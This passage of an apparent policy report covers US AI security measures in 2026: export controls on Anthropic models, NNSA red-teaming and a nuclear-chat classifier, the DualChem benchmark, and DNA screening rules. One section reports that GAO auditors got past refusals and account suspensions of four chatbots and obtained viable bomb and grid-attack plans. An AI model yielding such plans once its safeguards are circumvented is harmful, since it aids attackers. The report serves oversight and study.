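- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, dated from 25 June to 17 September and identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The index therefore confirms that the framework exists, and that it is short. It also shows officials approving lists of early users.

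The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and before the deadline for setting the threshold. The NSA may already have had a working threshold, which would fit the idea that it had been building tests since 2024. Or officials may have cleared partners case by case and called those models "covered" only later, when they compiled the index. Khan's description of an "almost vibes-based" approval system fits the second explanation better.

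The main legal dispute is over classification. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that Trump ordered secrecy only for the benchmarking method, and that the framework appears to be unclassified because officials reportedly discussed it with private companies. The government replied that releasing the records could cause grave damage to national security. Both positions have some merit. The order doesn't call for a secret framework, but it doesn't forbid one, and companies can employ people with security clearances.

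Officials also relied on an exemption for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. The deliberations part normally protects advice given before a decision, so it suits the draft order much better than the finished framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### The export controls on Anthropic

The administration restricted access to AI models without the framework, which was still two months from completion. On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. According to Protect Democracy's brief, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Kahn (2026) reported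 that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The bureau used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials normally apply export controls to goods and technical information that leave the country, or that a company gives to a foreigner inside it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this power covers access to a chatbot. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

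Commerce's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible, so a foreign laboratory might eventually copy much of what the model can do. The *Review* answers that an engineer with enough effort can also reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet export rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

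The letter's legal basis looks weak in other ways too. It restricted people of every foreign nationality, but relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia. A Biden rule would have created an export category for model weights, which might have given Commerce a firmer basis, but Trump officials had rescinded it in May 2025.

Commerce first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an undisclosed set of trusted partners. On 30 June, Lutnick told the company in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By the next day Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Bove called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

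OpenAI avoided a similar confrontation. On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, it agreed to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary measure, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as objecting to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

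### The argument that this is licensing

In section 3(c) of the order, Trump stated that he was not authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that he had little choice, because a compulsory scheme would need statutory authority and the order cites none.

The letter to Anthropic doesn't formally contradict that denial, because section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3, and Commerce relied on export control law. But a company's managers care more about whether the government can stop a launch than about which law it uses. In June they learned that Commerce was willing to act against a named company on a Friday evening, with no public warning and based on a contested reading of the law.

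The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But it argues that the steps together let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it, and that the threat of export controls makes it risky to refuse. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested within days that the ban on foreign users might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

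Critics on the right made much the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the supposedly voluntary programme as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The two think tanks' agreement is good evidence that the complaint isn't just partisan, though both relied on the same two cases.

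The licensing label is arguably wrong. A normal licensing system has published criteria and a legal penalty for operating without permission. No known law penalizes an American developer for skipping the framework, and open-weight developers reportedly fall outside it. Both interventions ended within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

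But the lack of criteria also supports the critics' case. A company that receives a confidential letter or an informal request has much less basis for a challenge than one refused an ordinary licence, which can usually find out which rule it broke and appeal. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the administration's approach as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules, which probably describes the events of June more accurately than "licensing" does.

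For 18 days Anthropic legally needed a licence to serve foreign customers. OpenAI had no such legal requirement but acted as though refusing would be unwise. Whether the finished framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part or releases a model over officials' objections, and no such case is publicly known. Until there is one, companies have good reason to treat the invitation as almost an instruction.

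### A revived task or a new one

Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) mocks the review as more or less the plan Biden's officials devised in 2023. The two are similar, except that Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to report to the government and Trump's order does not. The review is closer to the NSA's 2024 task, which concerned the same kind of capability, gave the same agency a major role, and also relied on classified tests and voluntary participation by companies.

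Biden ordered the tests as a precaution, when the best models still failed most of the public hacking puzzles. Trump had a new motive, since a developer had already withheld a model from the public because of its hacking ability. Officials now had to decide what to do about a particular product, which explains the threshold, the staged release and the effort to give defenders a head start. The 2024 task would have been little help with those decisions.

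The policy is probably partly a revival of Biden's and partly new, though not in equal measure. The idea of secret government tests for hacking ability returned, as did the NSA's role. The system for controlling access is a response to Mythos and would have been needed even if the NSA had carried out Biden's instruction perfectly. It isn't known whether the benchmarks grew out of earlier work at the AI Security Center. The order names only the NSA's director, though three days later NSPM-11 gave the centre a part in securing advanced models.

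Trump signed the new order three days before he rescinded the memorandum, so a public presidential order to test for offensive cyber capability remained in force without a gap. This is not true of any other dangerous capability the memorandum covered.

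## Testing for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons risk

When Trump rescinded the memorandum, he removed the public presidential order to test AI models for nuclear risk. But the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had started testing a commercial model six months before Biden ordered it to, and was still doing so seven months into Trump's term, so the rescission alone is weak evidence that the work has ended.

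### What Biden asked of the NNSA

Biden's order on nuclear testing was less demanding than his order to the NSA. It said the NSA "shall develop" classified cyber tests, but that the Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, "shall seek to develop" a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, so a serious attempt would have satisfied it. AGORA's copy of the memorandum lists automated evaluations, a red-teaming interface, secure facilities for classified and unclassified tests, and "technical and legal tooling" for moving government, open-weight and proprietary models into those facilities quickly and securely.

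Moving the models is probably the hardest of these jobs. Outside testers usually reach a company's model over the internet, but a computer that holds nuclear weapons data cannot be connected to it. The company must either hand over the weights, its most valuable product, or install and maintain a private copy inside a government system. Lawyers then have to settle who may copy or retrain the model and who deletes it afterwards.

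The 30-day limit on the first evaluation applied only once the NNSA had the model at a suitable level of classification, so a company and the agency could have spent months negotiating over access without breaking it. Thirty days was still a short time for the testing itself, because the testers had to examine the model's nuclear "knowledge, capabilities, and implications", and a list of factual questions covers only the first of those. A model might recite reactor physics accurately and still fail at a long calculation, or do the calculation well once it has the right software.

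### Why the work sits in the Energy Department

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until the government formally removes it from the category of restricted data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Most other US government information is secret only if an official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Courts have never settled how far the born-secret rule covers private people who work from open sources, and the same question applies to a chatbot's answers.

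The Energy Department administers this category of classified information, runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and already employs people with the access that examiners need. The law doesn't strictly require a single tester, because other agencies can get access too. Biden told Energy to work closely with the Commerce centre and the NSA. If he had put Commerce in charge, its staff would have had to rely on Energy for the test questions, the examiners and the building.

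The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns medical and industrial materials and isn't restricted data. For these weapons, the Department of Energy's expertise is a better reason to choose it.

In a separate clause, Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI analysis affects decisions to declassify documents, because AI systems had already recovered information from redacted and anonymised data. Officials who redacted documents in the 1990s did so with human readers in mind.

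### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

Because of the secrecy, government testers who find that a model can provide dangerous information may not be allowed to tell the developer what it is, so the developer can't easily block it. Anthropic's work with the NNSA, which began in April 2024, is the best public example of a way around this problem.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two groups.

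The NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could share its most useful test material, and they used invented conversations instead. Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

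The difficulty is that a legitimate nuclear researcher and a would-be bomb builder may ask similar questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). On the invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and was correct on 96.2% of its labels overall.

Those three figures roughly determine the mix of prompts in the test. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons query. The classifier missed 5.2% of weapons queries, and these misses were 3.8% of all prompts, so weapons queries must have been nearly three-quarters of the total. That leaves about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. A perfect score on those 80 is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would also get a perfect score almost half the time.

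Suppose that 10,000 people discuss nuclear subjects with a chatbot and ten of them want a weapon. With a 1% error rate, the classifier would catch nine or ten of those ten, but it would also flag about 100 students, engineers and worried newspaper readers, so roughly ten in every eleven flags would be wrong.

Something similar happened when Anthropic ran the classifier on some real Claude traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous-looking prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them, and the company has an obvious interest in its safeguard succeeding.

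Biden ordered tests of what models can do, and did not ask for a classifier to monitor what people ask them. The classifier also works only on Anthropic's own servers, so it can't protect against misuse of a stolen or open-weight model. However, Anthropic could hardly have built it without the red-teaming, which is close to what Biden ordered. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with the NNSA.

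### How much of the nuclear order the agency carried out

A lack of news isn't enough to show abandonment, which would take evidence such as an official's statement, a cancelled budget or the closure of a team. In the table, "unsettled" means that the evidence described here supports neither survival nor abandonment.

| Part of the order | Relevant public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Secure place to test | NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in one for a year | Evidence of completion, at least for one developer |
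| Human red-teaming | The same work | Evidence of completion |
| Automated evaluations | The NNSA checked the labels of an automated classifier, which is a related skill | Unsettled |
| Rapid, secure transfer of models | Claude reached a secure environment, at unknown speed | Partial evidence |
| First evaluation within 30 days | A year of testing, but no dated evaluation of a named model version | Evidence of testing, not of meeting the limit |
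| Yearly assessment for the president | Biden didn't require publication | Unsettled |

The NNSA's work doesn't meet the standard suggested earlier for a completed test, which requires a named version, a date and a result. Anthropic refers only to "Claude models" and doesn't publish what the red-teamers found. Still, Anthropic and the NNSA worked together for more than a year, across a change of president, and produced a tool that Anthropic put into use.

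How long the cooperation continued is less clear. It was still going on when Anthropic described it in August 2025. The Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk, in the dispute that led up to NSPM-11. The NNSA belongs to a different department and may have kept working with Anthropic, but evidence from 2025 is too early to show whether it did.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The Commerce centre set up the TRAINS taskforce on 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum. No clause of the memorandum called for the taskforce, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as a way to put the memorandum's approach into practice across the government.

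The founding members included the Pentagon's AI office, CISA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. They were to work together on new evaluations, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their remit covered nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, as well as conventional military capabilities, which aren't in the testing section of Biden's memorandum.

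The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state, one of the ten laboratories, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the head of its investment in generative AI, to the taskforce (PNNL, 2024). Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before deployment and work out whether people could use them for harm. Her background is relevant because such tests depend on knowing how people use a model as well as on knowing about weapons.

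TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office. When NIST updated its notice on 4 May 2026, it said the taskforce had "continued to expand" under the renamed centre and had participants from more than ten agencies. The original notice had listed six bodies, counting the NSA separately from the Defense Department. Agencies don't usually keep sending people to an inactive committee, and more agencies evidently chose to join this one even though Biden's officials had founded it.

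That is good evidence that the organisation survived, but much weaker evidence that testing took place. Neither the founding notice nor the update names a model that the taskforce examined or a weapon that it considered. The update also came a month before the rescission, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards. The memorandum had no clause on TRAINS, so the taskforce could continue without one. It may have become more useful, because agencies no longer had to send their test results to the Commerce centre within 30 days, and the taskforce gave them a place to share results voluntarily.

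### The roadmap and the pilot

Biden asked for a plan before any classified tests for chemical and biological weapons risk, whereas the NSA and the Energy Department had only 120 days to build their cyber and nuclear tests. Part of the reason is that no single agency is responsible for chemical and biological weapons. Expertise on pathogens and poisons is spread among health officials, the military, weapons laboratories and Homeland Security, and no secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act concentrates it in one agency.

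The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons, so foreign governments are unlikely to be surprised that a nuclear laboratory studies bomb design. But it has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so a secret programme to study how AI might help make them could look like a breach. Biden therefore wanted the testing plan itself to include safeguards against misunderstanding.

Energy, Homeland Security and the Commerce centre had to set out in the roadmap how many classified tests to run and in what order, how to protect sensitive material, and how to keep the programme going. By the dates in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024), Energy had only 60 days after the roadmap's deadline to open a pilot facility that followed the roadmap. Biden's staff presumably expected the department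 to adapt a secure laboratory it already had.

Homeland Security was to advise on whether proposed tests were feasible, help interpret the results and suggest ways to reduce any risk. This advice is needed because a raw score means little without knowledge of who is trying to build what. A high score on a step that terrorists already find easy matters less than a modest score on the step that usually stops them.

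The three tasks have different records:

- **Roadmap.** Its status is unsettled. All of the agencies that had to write it or be consulted sat on TRAINS from November 2024, six months before the deadline, so they had an obvious place to do the work. That is evidence of opportunity and nothing more. The finished document would have gone to the national security adviser, with no duty to publish it.
- **Energy Department pilot.** This is unsettled as well. The NNSA's secure tests of Claude show that the department could handle a commercial model safely, but they concerned nuclear risks, and chemical or biological tests need different specialists.
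- **Homeland Security's advice.** There is some evidence that it gave this. The department helped with the biological part of the o1 test in late 2024 and joined TRAINS. Both were largely unclassified, however, and Biden wanted its help with secret evaluations.

None of this amounts to evidence of abandonment, and neither does the rescission, which came almost eleven months after the pilot was due.

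The testing may also have moved to the Commerce Department. Under the May 2026 agreements, companies can let the Commerce centre test their models in classified settings, and the centre treats chemistry and biology as part of its national security work. It could therefore run the kind of classified tests Biden intended for the pilot. If it does, the testing has survived, but outside the department he chose and without the roadmap that was supposed to come first.

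Outsiders have been less able to find out about this testing since June 2026, when Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the Commerce centre to stop issuing public reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. The instruction evidently had exceptions, because the centre still published its findings on China's Kimi K3 in July. But it is another reason not to take the lack of a public report as evidence that no test took place.

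In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work, years after cutting the departments involved, because of growing fears that AI could enable biological attacks. That work could include testing models, though officials can strengthen biosecurity in many other ways, such as vaccines and checks on who buys DNA.

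### A chemistry benchmark

Chemistry had been the neglected part of the public tests since 2024. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the Commerce centre.

The partners had announced their research agreement in February 2025, a month after Trump took office. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked which national security subject to start with and the government chose chemistry. The benchmark is therefore some of the best public evidence that officials under Trump wanted chemical risks tested. It also fits the plan's recommendation to build evaluations and keep them up to date.

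Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem uses ambiguous questions that could come from a chemist making a useful material or a criminal making a poison. They cover molecular design, synthesis methods and information handling. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale kept them private because a model trained on a test can score well without understanding the subject.

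Scale ran about 30 leading models through the benchmark. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was also differed considerably from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered.

The team did not find that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, or answered more freely in the opposite case. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected this pattern and found its absence the most surprising result.

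This is partly a failure of safeguards. But most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question are presumably students and chemists, so a model that refused all of them would be useless to its intended users. Answering nearly everything might even be a defensible policy of openness. The worrying part is that the refusals bear no relation to the danger, which suggests that the safeguards don't take it into account at all.

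Risk is harder to estimate from the accuracy figures. Sehwag wanted to know how much a novice gains from using a model, which a benchmark can only measure indirectly. A novice who gets a wrong answer half the time may not be able to tell which answers are wrong, but a patient one can ask again, compare several models or try things out. Measuring the actual gain requires an experiment with people, as US AISI had suggested after testing o1.

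DualChem also took 20 months from agreement to publication, during which developers replaced their best models several times. A benchmark that takes this long would have to stay difficult for years to be worth the effort. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. Because DualChem is a company's unclassified product, it can't replace the secret chemical tests in Biden's roadmap, which would have drawn on intelligence about real weapons programmes.

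### The covert tests by Congress's auditors

In the plan, the White House added explosives to the list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside the executive branch and audits federal agencies for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for explosives risk, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and the economy.

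GAO tested four AI products for *Artificial Intelligence*, a report released on 18 November, and all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two tests concerned a bomb and two concerned the electrical grid. Specialists who checked the answers for GAO found the plans viable. The information wasn't new, but each product put it together in less than 12 hours, which GAO thought would otherwise take weeks or months.

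At some point, all four products refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. GAO's staff got past these measures with common techniques. One developer counted more than 300 prompts in its part of the exercise, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). About a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third an attempt to steer the user towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that his team had still got what it wanted.

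GAO tested each product only once and gave the products different tasks, so the results should not be used to rank them. Anthropic objected to the comparison. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. This is plausible, but confirming it would take another covert test.

GAO examined what an ordinary customer can get from a product with its safeguards on. The Commerce centre often receives models with weaker safeguards or none, so it learns what the models could do if their safeguards failed. Both kinds of test are necessary, and GAO's has the advantage of not needing the company's consent. GAO works for Congress, so its findings don't show that the executive branch carried out the plan's recommendation on explosives. GAO also didn't test for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

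### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The plan went further than the memorandum did on screening synthetic DNA, at least on paper. Laboratories can order DNA online or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Screening means comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer is legitimate.

Biden had asked agencies to support better screening tools, including tools to screen complete orders and data from "cloud labs", which run experiments for distant customers, and biofoundries, which automate the engineering of organisms. The plan proposed making screening a condition of federal research money.

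These aims complement each other, because screening does little good unless suppliers run the software and it catches dangerous sequences. AI design tools make detection harder because they may propose harmful sequences that look unlike any on a list of known dangers.

The requirement on federally funded buyers wasn't entirely new, either. Biden's officials had issued a screening framework in 2024, separately from the memorandum. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, researchers with money from the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and other federal funders would probably have to check from 26 April 2025 that their supplier followed it. Suppliers vouched for themselves by signing a form. The plan mainly added the promise of enforcement.

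Trump had also already ordered a new DNA screening policy in Executive Order 14292 of May 2025. The policy was due about two weeks after the plan came out, but the White House didn't issue it until 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
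|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the screening | Mainly the suppliers themselves | NIST verifies the screeners |
| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Privately funded buyers | Outside the requirement | Outside the requirement |

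An institution that violates the new policy can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people who take federal money. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

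This carries out most of what the White House recommended in the plan. But the plan called for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers with one another, so that a buyer refused by one company couldn't simply try the next. Under the new policy, as NTI describes it, the reports go to federal authorities, so other suppliers would be warned only if those authorities passed the information on.

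Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the views of three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves shorter pieces unchecked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, so the many already in laboratories remain a risk. She also noted that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

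Most of the argument is about scope, because a company or private laboratory that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may screen everybody, but those with no federally funded customers have little reason to bear the cost. Steptoe asked in 2025 how such a rule would deal with foreign suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) gives the hopeful answer that they may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. Whether they do depends on how much of their business comes from federally funded laboratories.

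Hopkins also helps explain why screening advanced further than the classified tests of biological risk. Both parties regard screening as a national security matter, and companies that already screen want the law to require it of everyone. NTI notes that these firms have had to compete with rivals who skip the safeguards. A screening requirement would remove that disadvantage, so the industry is more likely to accept it than a rule that only adds work.

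There has been almost no time to enforce the policy, which takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. At the end of November 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan called for enforcement, CITI Program was still advising research institutions to prepare before the purchasing deadlines arrived. The policy was detailed and included penalties, but none of its purchasing rules were in force yet.

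NIST now has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the screeners and attack them to see whether they work. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy was not sure the money would come. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them and have NIST test screeners against sequences designed by AI. Without a statute, a later president could withdraw the policy as easily as Trump withdrew the memorandum.

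## Funding, staff, leadership and publication of results

NIST can enforce DNA screening and test AI models only if Congress funds the work. A president's instruction can stay in force while the agency loses the money or staff to carry it out. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, argues that presidential power over agencies needs both control, the ability to direct an agency's leaders and staff, and capacity, a well-managed team that knows the subject. Biden's memorandum and Trump's plan both deal mainly with control, and neither came with its own funding.

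The law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs use the term "structural deregulation" for a president's deliberate weakening of agencies, through their budgets and staff, while their legal duties stay the same. In *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (2025), they saw this happening across the government within a month of Trump's return to office.

For a body that tests AI models, the signs to check are its money, its technical staff, how long its directors last, its access to models and what it publishes. The Commerce centre's record is mixed:

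| | Late 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress | Up to $10 million a year | Up to $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| Staff | Unclear | About 30 (estimate) |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | No permanent director; the head of NIST is acting |
| AI companies with testing agreements | 2 | At least 5 |
| Public reports on American models' dangerous capabilities | 2, in November and December | None since |

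### Money and staff

The centre's low budget dates from Biden's presidency, not from a cut by Trump. Congress allowed up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the same figure for fiscal 2026. But the centre now works with more companies, also assesses Chinese models, and runs longer tests. A simulated attack on a company network presumably uses far more computing time than a hacking puzzle did in 2024.

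The centre also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, puts this year's total funding at about $15 million. When the loan runs out, funding will return to $10 million unless Congress provides more.

An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, while Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the centre's budget. The ratios seem to differ because of the loan. Eight times $10 million and six times $15 million imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The £360 million in government money that The Star mentions presumably covers several years.

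Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the centre's staff. The Star counted roughly 100 people at the institute, so the centre probably has about 30. On these figures, the institute has around twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing as well as salaries.

It is harder to say how many people the centre had before January 2025, or how many it lost. Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. By then the administration had reportedly decided to dismiss all of NIST's probationary employees, most of whom were new to their jobs. The centre, founded little more than a year earlier, would have been especially exposed. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, warned that the layoffs would undermine the government's AI expertise and probably delay Trump's own AI goals. AI safety advocates also protested, according to the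 headline of Meyer (2025), *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

In Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), a former senior Commerce official predicted that an aversion to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term, but that the government would come to know less about what the most powerful models could do. There seems to be no public count of how many of the institute's own staff left, so the layoff reports are evidence that jobs were threatened, but not that any particular number were lost.

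The centre's workforce is small, but it kept some very good people. Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI and joined the institute under Biden.

The plan recommends recruiting leading AI researchers, which is hard for any government because companies pay much more. Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. American officials added a political obstacle in April 2026.

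### Two directors in four months

That month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. He closely matched the plan's description of a recruit. He left after four days, according to a Washington Post report cited in International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026). The White House pushed him out because some senior advisers, who hadn't heard about the appointment beforehand, worried about his recent ties to an AI company.

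Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account from people familiar with the matter. In it, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when Commerce chose someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts differ mainly on who made the decision.

The advisers' concern was reasonable, since a government tester who used to work for one of the companies under test may favour it. But there are other ways to handle such conflicts. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, sold his early investment in Anthropic after he joined. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's antipathy to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Whatever the motive, researchers at other AI companies had reason to think they could lose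 a government job because of the experience that qualified them for it.

Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who resigned on 20 July after about three months and gave no public reason. A Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director in the "coming weeks", but there still wasn't one sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its article.

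Raman also has to run all of NIST, and an acting head who may soon be replaced is in a weak position to argue with the White House over money or publication. The centre faced both arguments in 2026. A vacancy alone doesn't prove decline, though, and the British institute also had an interim director in May 2026.

### The halt on model reports

The June instruction to stop publishing model reports came while Fall was still in charge. The Wall Street Journal first reported it on 9 June, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays its account. Officials described the halt as a pause while the government carried out Trump's order on cyber testing. The centre was expected to keep evaluating models and sharing its findings inside government.

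Officials' stated concern was that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A report on a model could plausibly help attackers by showing which model is best at a particular task, or by describing a weakness in its safeguards before the developer has fixed it. The British government is the more open of the two, but its institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Officials in Washington haven't explained why they couldn't publish a shorter version without the dangerous details.

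Rivalry between officials may also have mattered. The Journal presented Trump's order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, one of the officials behind the halt. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

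The halt changed the public record less than the headlines suggest. The last report on an American model was already eighteen months old, so there was no regular series to stop, and the report on Kimi K3 still came out in July. The centre has also issued draft guidance since then, so the Associated Press overstated the halt when it wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The larger loss is probably the chance that the agreements with five companies would lead to more reports like the one on o1.

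Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's part in testing and wanted it to work with the centre. By August other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

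Biden's memorandum wouldn't have prevented the halt. The yearly reports it required were for the president, not the public, and AISI published its findings on Claude and o1 without the memorandum requiring it. But the yearly reports would have given someone outside the centre a written account of its work. The duty to write them ended four days before the halt became public. No published order now requires the centre to report its findings to the president, and officials have restricted what it can publish.

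### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, whose names are not public, to the White House and have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

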